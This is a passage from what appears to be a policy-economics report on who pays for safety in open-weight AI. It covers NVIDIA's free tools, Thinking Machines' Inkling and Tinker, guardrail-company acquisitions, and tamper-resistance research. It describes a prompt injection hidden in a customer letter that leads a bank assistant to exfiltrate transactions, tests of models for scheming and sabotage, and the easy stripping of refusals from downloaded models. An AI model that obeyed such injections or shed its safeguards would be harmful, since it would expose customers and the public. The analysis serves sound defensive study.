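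gpt-oss-safeguard does little about the first gap. It handles only text, and OpenAI's test of 14 languages measured general knowledge in a chat, where the larger version scored 85 per cent in Spanish and 60 per cent in Yoruba. OpenAI warns that this is not a direct measure of how well the model classifies content. Mistral's contribution to the Model Community, Shieldstral, does check images, but a classifier is not a substitute for a shared test of how well classifiers work. On the second gap, Meta's LlamaFirewall does more for agents than anything ROOST has released. As for the third, ROOST consulted thousands of practitioners in 2025, mostly people whose job is to keep platforms safe, and it is harder to tell how much influence the affected communities had.

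Free tools also depend on deployers wanting to use them. François and colleagues write that where regulation is unsettled, developers often adopt safety measures mainly to protect their reputation. A free guard model makes this cheaper, but a small, little-known company has less reputation to protect and may still decide not to rent the chip needed to run the model.

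## NVIDIA and Thinking Machines: free weights that sell chips and fine-tuning

OpenAI's larger guard model needs an NVIDIA H100 chip, so NVIDIA makes money when businesses adopt a free safety tool that OpenAI paid for. NVIDIA also gives away its own AI models and safety software. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, gives away a model called Inkling and charges for Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models. Both companies sell products whose sales could grow when a free model becomes safer. Tsoy's economic model leaves out such products.

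### How free models sell chips

A business that uses a closed model pays the developer, which provides the chips, while one that downloads an open-weight model has to buy or rent its own. It needs more computing power if it fine-tunes the model, and still more if it runs a guard model on every message.

NVIDIA gains from free weights if they lead businesses to use AI they would otherwise have gone without, or if they replace a closed model that ran on another company's chips. If the pharmacy moves its assistant from a closed model to an open-weight one and both run on NVIDIA chips, NVIDIA may sell no more than before. The largest AI companies have alternatives to NVIDIA. Google designs processors with Broadcom, and AMD has made billion-dollar deals with several AI laboratories, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. A pharmacy chain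 can't design its own chip, so NVIDIA probably has more bargaining power over thousands of small customers than over a few large ones.

Rival chip makers also gain when AI spreads. In the earlier inequality, ΔS was the extra sales that a free tool brings its maker. Splitting it in two shows how much the rivals matter:

C < (m × s × D) + L

D is the extra money businesses spend on AI chips from any manufacturer because of the tool, and s is the giver's share of that spending. As before, C is the tool's cost, m is the profit margin and L is the losses avoided.

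Suppose, using invented numbers, that a guardrail costs $20 million a year and adds $60 million to chip spending, and that every manufacturer earns a 50 per cent margin. A manufacturer with 80 per cent of the market gets $48 million of the sales and $24 million of profit, so it builds the tool. One with 10 per cent would earn only $3 million and would leave it to others. Alder cancelled its guard model because Birch could take half of the new business. NVIDIA has the biggest share of the AI chip market, so it loses less of the new business to competitors and can profit even from tools that work on their hardware.

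### NVIDIA's free tools

NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists the company's free safety software, much of it for agents.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | Helps a deployer enforce its safety policies |
| Garak | Checks a model for data leaks, prompt injections and jailbreaks before launch |
| OpenShell | Restricts what an agent can see, touch and do |
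| NOOA | Makes an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit |
| NeMo Anonymizer and Safe Synthesizer | Protect sensitive data and generate artificial data to use in its place |

The pharmacy's engineers could run Garak before launch to find questions that make the assistant fail. NeMo Guardrails would then sit between the website and the model and apply the pharmacy's rules to questions and answers. If the pharmacy later added an agent to reorder stock, OpenShell could let it read the stock records but not customers' prescriptions. NVIDIA also publishes guard models that check questions and answers. It trained some of them from Meta's Llama, so Meta's spending lowered NVIDIA's costs too.

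The complement argument explains these tools well, because a business that is afraid to give an agent access to its records won't buy chips to run one. But like Meta's guardrails, these tools do nothing to stop people who download a model to misuse it.

NVIDIA's incentive is less clear when a safeguard reduces computing. Anthropic's newest classifiers use a small fraction of the computing that the older ones did because a probe does most of the checking. A free equivalent for open-weight models would make safe deployment cheaper, which might bring NVIDIA more customers, but each customer would need fewer chips for checking. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

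### The July letter

By summer 2026, restrictions on open-weight models looked possible, and they could cost NVIDIA sales. Fortune (2026) reported that officials in Washington were worried because Chinese models such as Kimi K3 rivalled leading American ones on benchmarks at much lower cost. NVIDIA says it signed an open letter in July, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", with more than 200 other companies and organisations. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, co-wrote the letter, which claims that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", speed up innovation and give countries more independence (Fortune, 2026).

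OpenAI and Google also signed, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Both have released open-weight models alongside their closed ones, which makes their signing less surprising.

CBS News reported that Anthropic keeps Claude on its own servers, which lets it ban dangerous users and learn from their misuse. This is an argument for controlled access, though not necessarily for banning open weights. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells controlled access.

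NVIDIA's main example on the other side is the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, after closed models refused to help with the investigation, Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. The case is good evidence that defenders need capable models that don't mistake them for attackers, but weaker evidence that everyone should be able to download such models, because a closed developer could give vetted defenders a less restricted version.

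Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic already gives selected organisations, including NVIDIA, early access to its Mythos model for security work, according to IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*. But a company under attack might not have time to apply for special access, and it might be unwilling to send evidence of the break-in to an outside supplier.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

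On 27 July NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that share free tools for AI safety and cyber defence. Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, told Tech.eu that the alliance came about partly because Washington was discussing new laws on AI, including open models, and NVIDIA wanted "to get ahead of the conversation". The launch post also asks policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets and avoid blanket restrictions on them. So L in NVIDIA's inequality includes the chip sales it would lose to a ban.

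More than 120 organisations had joined the Alliance by 4 August, including Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Mistral, Hugging Face and Thinking Machines. In October, Tech.eu reported that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that supports open-source software and was a founding partner, took over the Alliance in September. This should reassure members that worried about building a project for NVIDIA.

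NVIDIA's launch post and the Alliance's home page give no budget or number of engineers, so it's unclear how much anyone has committed to the Alliance. By contrast, when the Linux Foundation launched a related project called Akrites in June 2026, the founding members committed staff and funding to securing important open-source software. In March the Linux Foundation had also announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from seven donors, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Those three are outside the Alliance, but they have their own reason to fund open-source security, because AI now finds software flaws faster than volunteer maintainers can deal with them.

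The Alliance's main joint project is the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would warn anyone affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. Each company would like to read the others' reports but has a reason to withhold its own embarrassing ones. Confidentiality weakens that reason but doesn't remove it. OpenAI's absence from the Alliance is a particular problem for SAFE, because OpenAI's agents caused the incident that NVIDIA uses to justify the Alliance.

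SAFE was still a proposal after the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as its current request for comments. Members have published software in the meantime, but it is hard to tell how much of it came out of the Alliance's work. NVIDIA released NOOA at the launch. Mistral released its guard model Shieldstral on the day of the SAFE announcement, but also contributed it to ROOST's Model Community. Microsoft's PyRIT, a tool for attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, dates from 2024. SpaceXAI has published the code of its Grok programming agent but so far only plans to release the weights of its Grok models.

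When Tech.eu asked whether the Alliance was merely symbolic, Weatherford pointed to the number of participants and said hundreds more companies were waiting for approval. A large membership is weak evidence of effort, because a company could join to oppose restrictions on open weights and then contribute nothing new. The tools mostly protect businesses that deploy agents. NVIDIA acknowledges that people can strip safeguards from open models, but neither of its posts describes a contribution that would make this harder.

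### Buying Hugging Face

In September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, about 86 times its annual revenue of $150 million, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026). At that price, NVIDIA presumably expects to gain from more than Hugging Face's own profits. The site hosts three million models, and everyone who downloads one needs hardware, such as NVIDIA's chips, to run it.

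Hugging Face had turned down a $500 million investment from NVIDIA, reportedly because it did not want one dominant investor. Its neutrality matters to the 18 million developers who use it, some of whom run models on competing chips. Huang therefore promised in NVIDIA's announcement that the site would stay open to every model builder, cloud and type of chip, and that nobody would have to use NVIDIA's hardware.

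NVIDIA could keep this promise and still profit, because it would win most of the extra chip sales anyway. The promise would become more expensive if competitors won more of those sales. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) suggests NVIDIA may steer developers towards its own products. According to NDTV, the US Department of Justice has asked whether the Hugging Face purchase would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. NVIDIA expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

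The purchase also matters for misuse because a site that hosts models can remove versions that people have modified for harmful purposes, one of the few controls left after an open-weight release. Huang's promises about choice of models and hardware don't cover how much Hugging Face will spend on finding such versions. A richer owner could pay for more checking and is a more attractive target for lawsuits, so L would probably rise. But if NVIDIA removed too many models, developers could accuse it of breaking its promise to stay open to everyone.

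### Inkling is free, Tinker is not

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, so businesses can use, modify and sell it without paying. The company promotes Inkling as a good base for customisation and does not claim that it is the strongest model available. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company plans to earn its revenue from Tinker instead of charging for access to the model.

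Suppose the pharmacy wants an assistant that answers in the style of its own pharmacists. It could download Inkling, rent chips and hire an engineer to run the training. Or it could use Tinker and send its examples to Thinking Machines, which would run the training on its own hardware. The weights are the same either way, so a pharmacy that uses Tinker is paying for convenience.

Tinker launched in October 2025, before Inkling existed, and its customers fine-tuned open-weight models that other developers had trained. Thinking Machines was then in the same position as Birch, earning money from models that others had released for free. Now it is also in Alder's position, because a competitor can offer fine-tuning of Inkling and benefit from any safety work that Thinking Machines put into the weights.

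NVIDIA also benefits from this arrangement, because more fine-tuning on Tinker means more use of its chips. Thinking Machines trained Inkling on NVIDIA systems (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026), and the two companies have a partnership.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company's own staff tested Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. They checked the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, their willingness to help with other harmful requests, and their responses to harmful prompts that spanned 17 languages and included images and audio.

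It also gave four outside organisations early access to the models. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the models responded to vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to get the models to reveal dangerous knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models could detect when they were being tested.

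Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its tests of dangerous capabilities. This approach resembles OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss and is the most relevant of the three for an open-weight model. The altered versions performed about as well as existing open-weight models on those tests. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

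That conclusion depends on the comparison, but the post gives no scores and doesn't name the models it compared. Özcan and colleagues' objection that OpenAI was using a moving target applies here too. Thinking Machines partly anticipates this objection, writing that matching existing models is not sufficient by itself and that it also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use. It promises a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping a release.

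The company also disclosed little about the training data. Willison, who welcomed the release, quotes its statement that it used publicly available material from the internet and that "certain datasets were also obtained from third parties". Axios adds that the final training phase used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A deployer could not tell from the statement whether Inkling had learned from dangerous biology papers or private records. A fuller account would take little work to write, but it could expose the company to copyright claims, so the company has a financial reason to disclose less.

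The post also gives Tinker a role in releasing models safely. A developer could first offer a model through a monitored API, then allow fine-tuning on a service such as Tinker, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. On Tinker, Thinking Machines can watch for misuse, maintain guardrails and cut off a customer, which restores some of the control that an open-weight release gives up.

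Keeping a stronger model at the Tinker stage would also be good for Thinking Machines' business, because no competitor could offer fine-tuning of it. The safety argument may still be right, but the company would have a financial reason to find the evidence for full release insufficient. It released Inkling's weights despite this incentive.

### Paying researchers in credits

In August 2026, Thinking Machines offered grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* suggests topics including safeguards that survive tampering and risk forecasts, but doesn't give the total budget or number of awards.

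A Tinker credit costs Thinking Machines less than its face value because Tinker's price includes a profit margin. Tinker also uses LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Several customers can therefore share one copy of a model (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which reduces the hardware each job needs.

Suppose a researcher receives $50,000 in credits and spends $40,000 of them, and providing the computing costs Thinking Machines half of what it normally charges. The grant then costs the company $20,000, plus the profit on any Tinker time the researcher would have bought anyway. The cost is lower if the machines would otherwise have been idle. A cash grant of $50,000 would cost the full amount, and the researcher could spend it on a competitor's service.

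Credits also bring the company future business. A researcher who spends months writing code for Tinker has a reason to stay, much like the deployers in Xu and colleagues' model whose experience doesn't carry over to a rival. Published results can show other customers what the service can do. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the company had already offered credits to students and academics, starting at $250 per student for teaching.

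Researchers still gain a lot from Tinker. Many university groups can't afford the hardware to fine-tune a large model repeatedly, and Tinker lets them choose their own data and training methods. They could repeat the worst-case test on Inkling to check the company's conclusion independently. Stanford and the safety organisation Redwood Research were using Tinker when it launched, so researchers found it useful before the safety grants existed.

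Thinking Machines notes that labelling hazardous training data often requires scarce experts, however, and credits can't pay their salaries. Training with LoRA also only partly simulates an attack, because a safeguard that survives this lighter form of training could still fail when someone retrains all the weights on their own machines.

Thinking Machines does give cash for some research. Its grants for work on interactivity (AI that people can talk to and work with in real time) offer $100,000 plus $25,000 in credits, according to Distill Intelligence's *Thinking Machines announces interactivity research grants*. That work is close to the company's own products. The difference is what we would expect if the complement argument were right. It doesn't prove that safety matters less to Thinking Machines, because the safety grants may serve projects that mostly need computing.

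### What chips and fine-tuning do not pay for

The table applies the complement condition to both companies. It shows how strong a commercial reason each company has to fund each type of work, not how much the company spends.

| Safety work | NVIDIA, which sells chips | Thinking Machines, which sells fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for businesses using agents | Strong: more businesses will run agents | Moderate: customers want safe products, but can get guardrails elsewhere |
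| Keeping a model safe during a customer's own fine-tuning | Moderate: fine-tuning uses chips | Strong: it improves the paid service |
| Stopping misuse of the company's own service | Moderate, if it completes the Hugging Face purchase | Strong: misuse on Tinker is clearly its problem |
| Safeguards that survive hostile retraining | Weak, apart from the threat of a ban | Weak, apart from the threat of a ban |
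| Publishing unfavourable test results | Weak: they could discourage buyers | Weak: they could discourage buyers |

Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. If the pharmacy's training examples made its assistant give careless advice about doses, the pharmacy would blame Tinker or stop using it. Thinking Machines therefore has a direct reason to fund research on preventing this. NVIDIA benefits less directly, by selling the chips that a successful project would use.

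Hostile retraining is different because the person doing it may never pay Thinking Machines. A safeguard that resists all retraining could also make Inkling harder to customise, which would damage the product Tinker sells. NVIDIA has no such conflict, but it sells chips whether or not a downloaded model still refuses dangerous requests.

The threat of a ban could change this for both companies. If a serious attack with an open-weight model led to restrictions, NVIDIA could lose chip sales and Thinking Machines could lose the free models that Tinker depends on, so L could be large. But the same ban would hurt every company that relies on open weights, so each can hope that another will pay for the research. Lobbying against the ban is also much cheaper than inventing a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build. Thinking Machines' grants invite work on that safeguard, but they pay only for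 the computing.

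## Guardrail companies and the businesses that buy from them

Guardrail companies charge for safety tools directly, so they don't need to recover the cost by selling chips or fine-tuning. Deployers pay them to scan downloaded models, filter prompts and answers, test applications and monitor AI agents. Larger companies have started buying guardrail companies. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company with $9.2 billion in annual revenue, paid $634.5 million for Protect AI.

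### One bank's purchase

Suppose a bank wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. The bank runs an open-weight model on its own machines so that account details stay inside the bank. The model's developer has no contract with the bank and sees none of its traffic, so the bank turns to a security company.

A business that downloads a model first needs to check that the files are safe. Some model files can contain code that runs as soon as a program opens them, so an attacker could post a copy of a popular model with malicious code inside. According to the research firm Sacra, the start-up Promptfoo makes a free scanner, ModelAudit, that looks for unsafe code and known vulnerabilities in at least 42 file formats. The scanner doesn't run the model, so it can't show how the model will answer questions.

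The bank then tests the finished assistant. A tester might hide an instruction in a customer's letter telling the assistant to send a year of transactions to an outside address. If the assistant sends the data, Promptfoo's software can use the finding to create a rule that blocks similar requests once the assistant is live. These rules apply to the model's inputs and outputs and to its exchanges with other software, such as the bank's payment system.

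If the bank later lets agents move money, it will want to know which agent did what and on whose authority. A gateway sits between the agents and the models they use, so the bank can monitor the agents and keep records in one place. Palo Alto Networks bought Portkey, which makes such gateways, in May 2026 (Palo Alto Networks, 2026).

A closed developer would have covered some of these costs through its usage fee.

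| Cost | With a closed model | With an open-weight model on the bank's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the model file | The developer pays | The bank pays |
| Repairing the model's refusals | The developer pays | The bank pays |
| Filters for serious misuse, such as weapons questions | The developer pays | The bank pays or goes without |
| Filters for the bank's own rules and records | The bank pays | The bank pays |
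| Tests of the finished assistant | The bank pays | The bank pays |
| Monitoring for abuse | The developer and the bank each pay for part | The bank pays |
| Chips to run the filters | The developer and the bank each pay for part | The bank pays |

Some of these costs recur. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards in ways that standard tests often miss. The bank should therefore repeat its tests each time it retrains the assistant, preferably with attacks designed for its own business.

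The bank could use free guard models from Meta or OpenAI instead of a paid filter, but someone would still have to connect them to its systems, update them and provide support when they fail. This work is much of what a guardrail company sells. Promptfoo's product, for example, can use OpenAI's free Moderation API as one of its filters.

A guardrail company can also reduce the duplicated effort that Tsoy's model predicts among open-weight deployers. It can study a new attack once, update its filter and spread the cost over all its customers, much as a closed developer does. The Swiss-American company Lakera learns about attacks from Gandalf, an online game whose players try to trick an AI model for fun, whereas Anthropic offered prize money for similar work. Check Point (2025), which bought Lakera, reports more than 80 million attack patterns from the game.

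### Why customers of closed models buy the same products

A closed developer's filters screen for requests that would be dangerous from anyone. They can't detect that one bank customer is asking for another's balance, because only the bank knows who may see which account. Recognising the hidden instruction in the letter as theft also requires the bank's records, because sending transactions to an email address is normal if the address belongs to the customer.

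Many businesses also use more than one model. A separate guardrail lets them apply the same rules to every model and makes it easier to change suppliers. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, planned to build AI checks into products that its customers' data already passes through. Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) says this would let the company see all of a customer's AI traffic, whichever developer's model the customer uses.

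OpenAI evidently expects its customers to want more than its built-in safeguards. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo and planned to add the start-up's tests to Frontier, its platform for building and running AI agents. It listed prompt injections, jailbreaks, data leaks and misused tools among the faults businesses needed to find. It also promised reports to help them document their testing for regulators and auditors.

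### How much protection does the bank get?

Check Point, which sells Lakera's product, says that it detects more than 98 per cent of attacks, wrongly flags fewer than 0.5 per cent of harmless messages and takes less than 50 milliseconds. Check Point's announcement doesn't describe the test or name anyone outside the two companies who checked the results. Meta's Llama Guard did much better on Meta's own test than on other people's, so Lakera's product will probably score lower on a buyer's own traffic.

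Even if Check Point's figures are right, the bank will have a lot of false alarms. Suppose its assistant receives a million messages a month, of which 1,000 are attacks. At exactly the rates Check Point gives, the filter catches 980 attacks and misses 20, but also flags 4,995 harmless messages. About five out of six flagged messages are harmless. If an employee spends two minutes on each false alarm, reviewing them all takes more than 160 hours a month.

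The bank could block flagged messages automatically to save staff time, but it would turn away thousands of honest customers. It could also raise the flagging threshold and miss more attacks. The best choice depends on what an attack could do. The bank can tolerate many more missed attacks on an assistant that only explains opening hours than on an agent that moves money.

Before signing a contract, the bank could test competing products on a sample of its own past messages and some new attacks. This costs more than reading the brochures, and each bank that does it repeats work that could be done once and published for all of them. A published comparison would be a public good, so no single bank has much reason to pay for one.

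### Four companies and their buyers

Between 2024 and 2026, larger companies bought four of the best-known independent sellers.

| Company | Buyer | Date | Price | Where the technology went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Completed September 2024 | Undisclosed | Cisco AI Defense |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Completed 22 July 2025 | $634.5 million | Prisma AIRS |
| Lakera | Check Point | Completed in the last quarter of 2025 | About $190 million, net of cash | Check Point's security platform |
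| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced 9 March 2026 | Undisclosed | OpenAI Frontier |

Cisco owned a stake in Robust Intelligence, a start-up that sold automated tests and an "AI Firewall", before it bought the rest of the company. Cisco wrote on its blog that it completed the purchase on 24 September, but gave the date as October on a later web page. The start-up's technology is now central to AI Defense, Cisco's product for protecting business AI.

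Palo Alto Networks' annual report gives the most detail about what a buyer thought it was getting. The company valued Protect AI's technology at $70 million and attributed $515.8 million of the price to goodwill, mainly the staff and the expected benefits of combining the two companies' products. It put no separate value on Protect AI's customer relationships. In the same year, it valued the customer relationships it acquired with IBM's QRadar business at $464 million. These are accounting estimates and don't reveal Protect AI's sales, but they suggest that Palo Alto Networks was paying mostly for a team and for something new to sell to its more than 70,000 customers.

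CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* estimated the price at $300 million when the deal was announced. Check Point (2026) later reported paying about $190 million in net cash, so the estimate was either too high or included something that Check Point's figure did not. CTech also lists similar purchases by the security companies Cato Networks, SentinelOne and Tenable, so the four deals in the table were part of a wider trend.

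Promptfoo began in 2024 as a free testing tool and later added a paid platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026). Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that the company had 23 employees and that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, along with teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* gives lower figures of more than 125,000 developers and at least 30 Fortune 500 companies. Neither source gives the number of paying users.

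The security companies had an advantage over the start-ups because businesses were already buying other protection from them. A bank that has approved a supplier may find it easier to add AI guardrails to that contract than to investigate a new company. In the completion announcement from Palo Alto Networks (2025), an executive at the contractor Leidos praised the convenience of a single vendor. Leidos was a partner of both companies, so the praise is not independent, but the argument is plausible. Relying on a single vendor can also make it harder for a business to leave when prices go up.

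### What happened to the free tools

Promptfoo's free tool remained available after the sale, at least at first. OpenAI and the founders promised to keep developing it, and the founders said it would continue to support many companies' models. In April 2026, Promptfoo's code page described Promptfoo as "now part of OpenAI" and still offered the tool under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change the code. The tool could still compare OpenAI's models with those from Anthropic and others, and the page listed Anthropic as a user of the tool.

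The arrangement still creates a conflict of interest. A bank might use Promptfoo to decide whether OpenAI's model or a competitor's is safer, and OpenAI now controls the test. OpenAI could favour itself without falsifying results, for example by adding new tests to Frontier first or by being slow to support a rival's latest model. Because the code is public, outsiders can check it for bias. If OpenAI neglects the project, they can also continue it under another name at their own expense.

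OpenAI has a reason to keep the tool good, because better tests should help sell Frontier. It has less reason to pay for tests of other developers' models, including the open-weight models that banks run themselves.

The other three buyers don't depend on selling a general-purpose AI model, so they have little to gain by excluding any company's models. They earn more if their guardrails work with everything a customer uses. They may not have the same interest in free tools. Protect AI had published free software as well as selling a platform. Palo Alto Networks made no promise about the free software when it completed the purchase, and it is unclear how much work the company has put into it since. Check Point kept Gandalf going, which makes sense because its players supply data for a paid product.

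In April 2025, after buying Robust Intelligence, Cisco launched a group called Foundation AI that drew on the start-up's work. The group published free, open-source security tools, including a reasoning model for security applications (Cisco, 2025). The model may be useful to a bank's security staff, but it doesn't replace a filter on the bank's assistant.

### What deployers want

In 2024, Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed members of the AI Alliance about their safety needs and collected 110 responses. The Alliance is a group of companies, universities and non-profits that supports open AI. Meta and IBM led the work, and two contributors came from HydroX AI, which sells safety services, so some of the people running the survey stood to gain from demand for such tools.

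On average, respondents rated safety's importance to their applications at about 8 out of 10. Their main motives were legal concerns, regulation and customer satisfaction, in that order, and some mentioned pressure from competitors. The EU's AI Act was the regulation they thought about most, even outside Europe. OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama were the most popular models, which fits the idea that sellers need to support both closed and open-weight models.

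Their top request was for better safety evaluations, because they did not trust the existing benchmarks. Automated attack testing and better guardrails came next. Two-thirds had not come across a use of AI that was too risky to deploy. That could mean that their projects were harmless, that their safeguards worked, or that they had not looked hard for risks.

The survey has several weaknesses as a guide to the whole market. About half of the respondents came from large businesses, which made up only 19 per cent of the Alliance's members, and all of them had already joined a group with an interest in open AI. The published findings also contain no spending figures, and someone who rates safety at 8 out of 10 might still reject a $300,000 quote.

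Company accounts don't show how much revenue comes from AI guardrails. Palo Alto Networks, for example, divides its revenue into products, subscriptions and support. The prices paid for guardrail companies are a poor substitute, since they reflect what the acquirers hoped to sell in future.

### Harm that costs the buyer nothing

Most of the motives in the survey involve avoiding costs to the deployer, such as lawsuits, fines and lost customers. Guardrail companies have designed their products to help avoid the same costs. This works well for both deployers and the public when their interests coincide. For example, a bank that protects account records to avoid a fine also protects its customers.

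Suppose protection costs the bank $800,000 a year in software, chips and staff, and prevents $2 million in losses from leaked records, fraud and complaints, so the bank buys it. The bank could also add a filter that stops customers from using the assistant to write scam emails to other people. The filter would cost $100,000 and save the victims $1 million, but it would save the bank only $20,000, so a bank that considers only its own finances would leave it out. The victims would willingly pay for the filter, but they don't know in advance that they will be scammed.

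A law can change this decision. If the bank faced expected fines of $200,000 for helping with scams, the filter would be worth buying. But a regulator would have to notice the scams and trace them to the bank. The bank might also find it cheaper to buy a filter that looks good in an audit than one that works.

Guardrails offer even less protection when the deployer means harm, because the deployer writes the rules. A dishonest lender could use the bank's software to ensure that its agent never reveals a customer's data and always pushes the most expensive loan. The filter would work as designed, and if the lender ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would never know.

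The developer could forbid such uses in the model's licence but would have trouble enforcing the ban. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. A security company is in no better position, since it can refuse a suspicious customer but has no control over people who never ask for its products.

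## Grant-funded research on safeguards that survive modification

When someone downloads a model and runs it privately, the only safeguards that apply are those in its weights. Tamper resistance, meaning how well those safeguards survive changes to the weights, is therefore the main technical defence against misuse after an open-weight release. Hardly anyone buys it, and much of the published research depends on support from governments, foundations, universities and companies that donate computing.

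### Why tamper resistance has few customers

A user who wants to remove a safeguard will not pay for a stronger one. A careful deployer such as the bank will pay for safety, but it can filter the model's inputs and outputs and does not need to protect the weights from its own engineers.

Accidental damage is an exception, because the bank would pay to stop its own fine-tuning from weakening the model's refusals. But a safeguard that survives an ordinary company's fine-tuning can still fail when somebody retrains the model specifically to remove it.

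Developers may have a legal reason to pay. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) argues that existing law requires AI developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a developer whose model is easy to adapt for serious harm could be liable. Liability would raise L, the losses a developer avoids by paying for safety. The incentive is weak for now, because a court would probably not expect developers to take a precaution that nobody has yet made work.

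Casper and colleagues describe private incentives for this research as "currently limited" and say the work is high-risk and low-reward for researchers. They reviewed developers' reports on ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, at least briefly. Only the report for OpenAI's gpt-oss covered tests of a deliberately altered model, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Developers may have done work they didn't report. Thinking Machines has since tested altered versions of Inkling.

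### How widely people remove refusals

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them so that the model stops refusing requests, and free software has made this easy for people with little expertise. In May 2026, Financial Times reporters altered Meta's Llama 3.3 this way in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The software's developer told them people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times.

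Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. This count probably overlaps with the software author's, so adding the two would count some models twice.

These figures don't measure harm. The 13 million is the author's own claim, and one person can download many models. Security researchers use altered models to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. Other users want pornography or dislike being refused. But WXXI News also reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Nobody can tell how common such cases are, because the models run on private computers.

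Google told the reporters that removing refusals was a known problem for all open models and that it tested its own models before launch. A person close to Meta said the company withholds models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can mitigate the risk sufficiently. Both responses rely on the developer deciding before release that the model will be acceptable without its refusals.

### Training a model to resist attack

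Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the safeguards themselves last longer. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats four steps:

1. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model to restore a harmful ability.
2. Measure how much of that ability the attacker recovers.
3. Measure how far the model's ordinary abilities have drifted from the original.
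4. Adjust the weights to reduce both.

In simplified form, the training tries to minimise

a × H + b × D

where H is the harmful ability that remains after the simulated attack, D is the damage to ordinary abilities, and a and b set the importance of each. A developer could make H very small by wrecking the model, so the method is useful only if D stays small too.

Researchers measure attacks partly in steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights once using a small batch of examples. Earlier safeguards failed after a few steps. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it could withstand hundreds of steps while preserving the model's other abilities.

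Later tests were less favourable. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering in *TamperBench*, searching for the most damaging settings of each. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general-knowledge test, since a model that can no longer answer questions is of little use to criminals. They scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant and convincing answers. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack.

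TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same Llama model without TAR. But even before any attack, the TAR version scored only about 0.18 on general knowledge, against about 0.45 for the version without it. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A business using TAR would have to accept a much less capable model in return for slightly more protection for other people.

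Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied them to three models. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 steps and mostly harmless data. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score of one Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. This is encouraging for the bank, whose training data is mostly harmless, but a deliberate attacker has no reason to stop after 64 steps.

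Most of the models had no more than 8 billion parameters, although a few tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. All the defences aimed to preserve refusals. Hossain and colleagues did not test defences that keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

### Leaving the knowledge out

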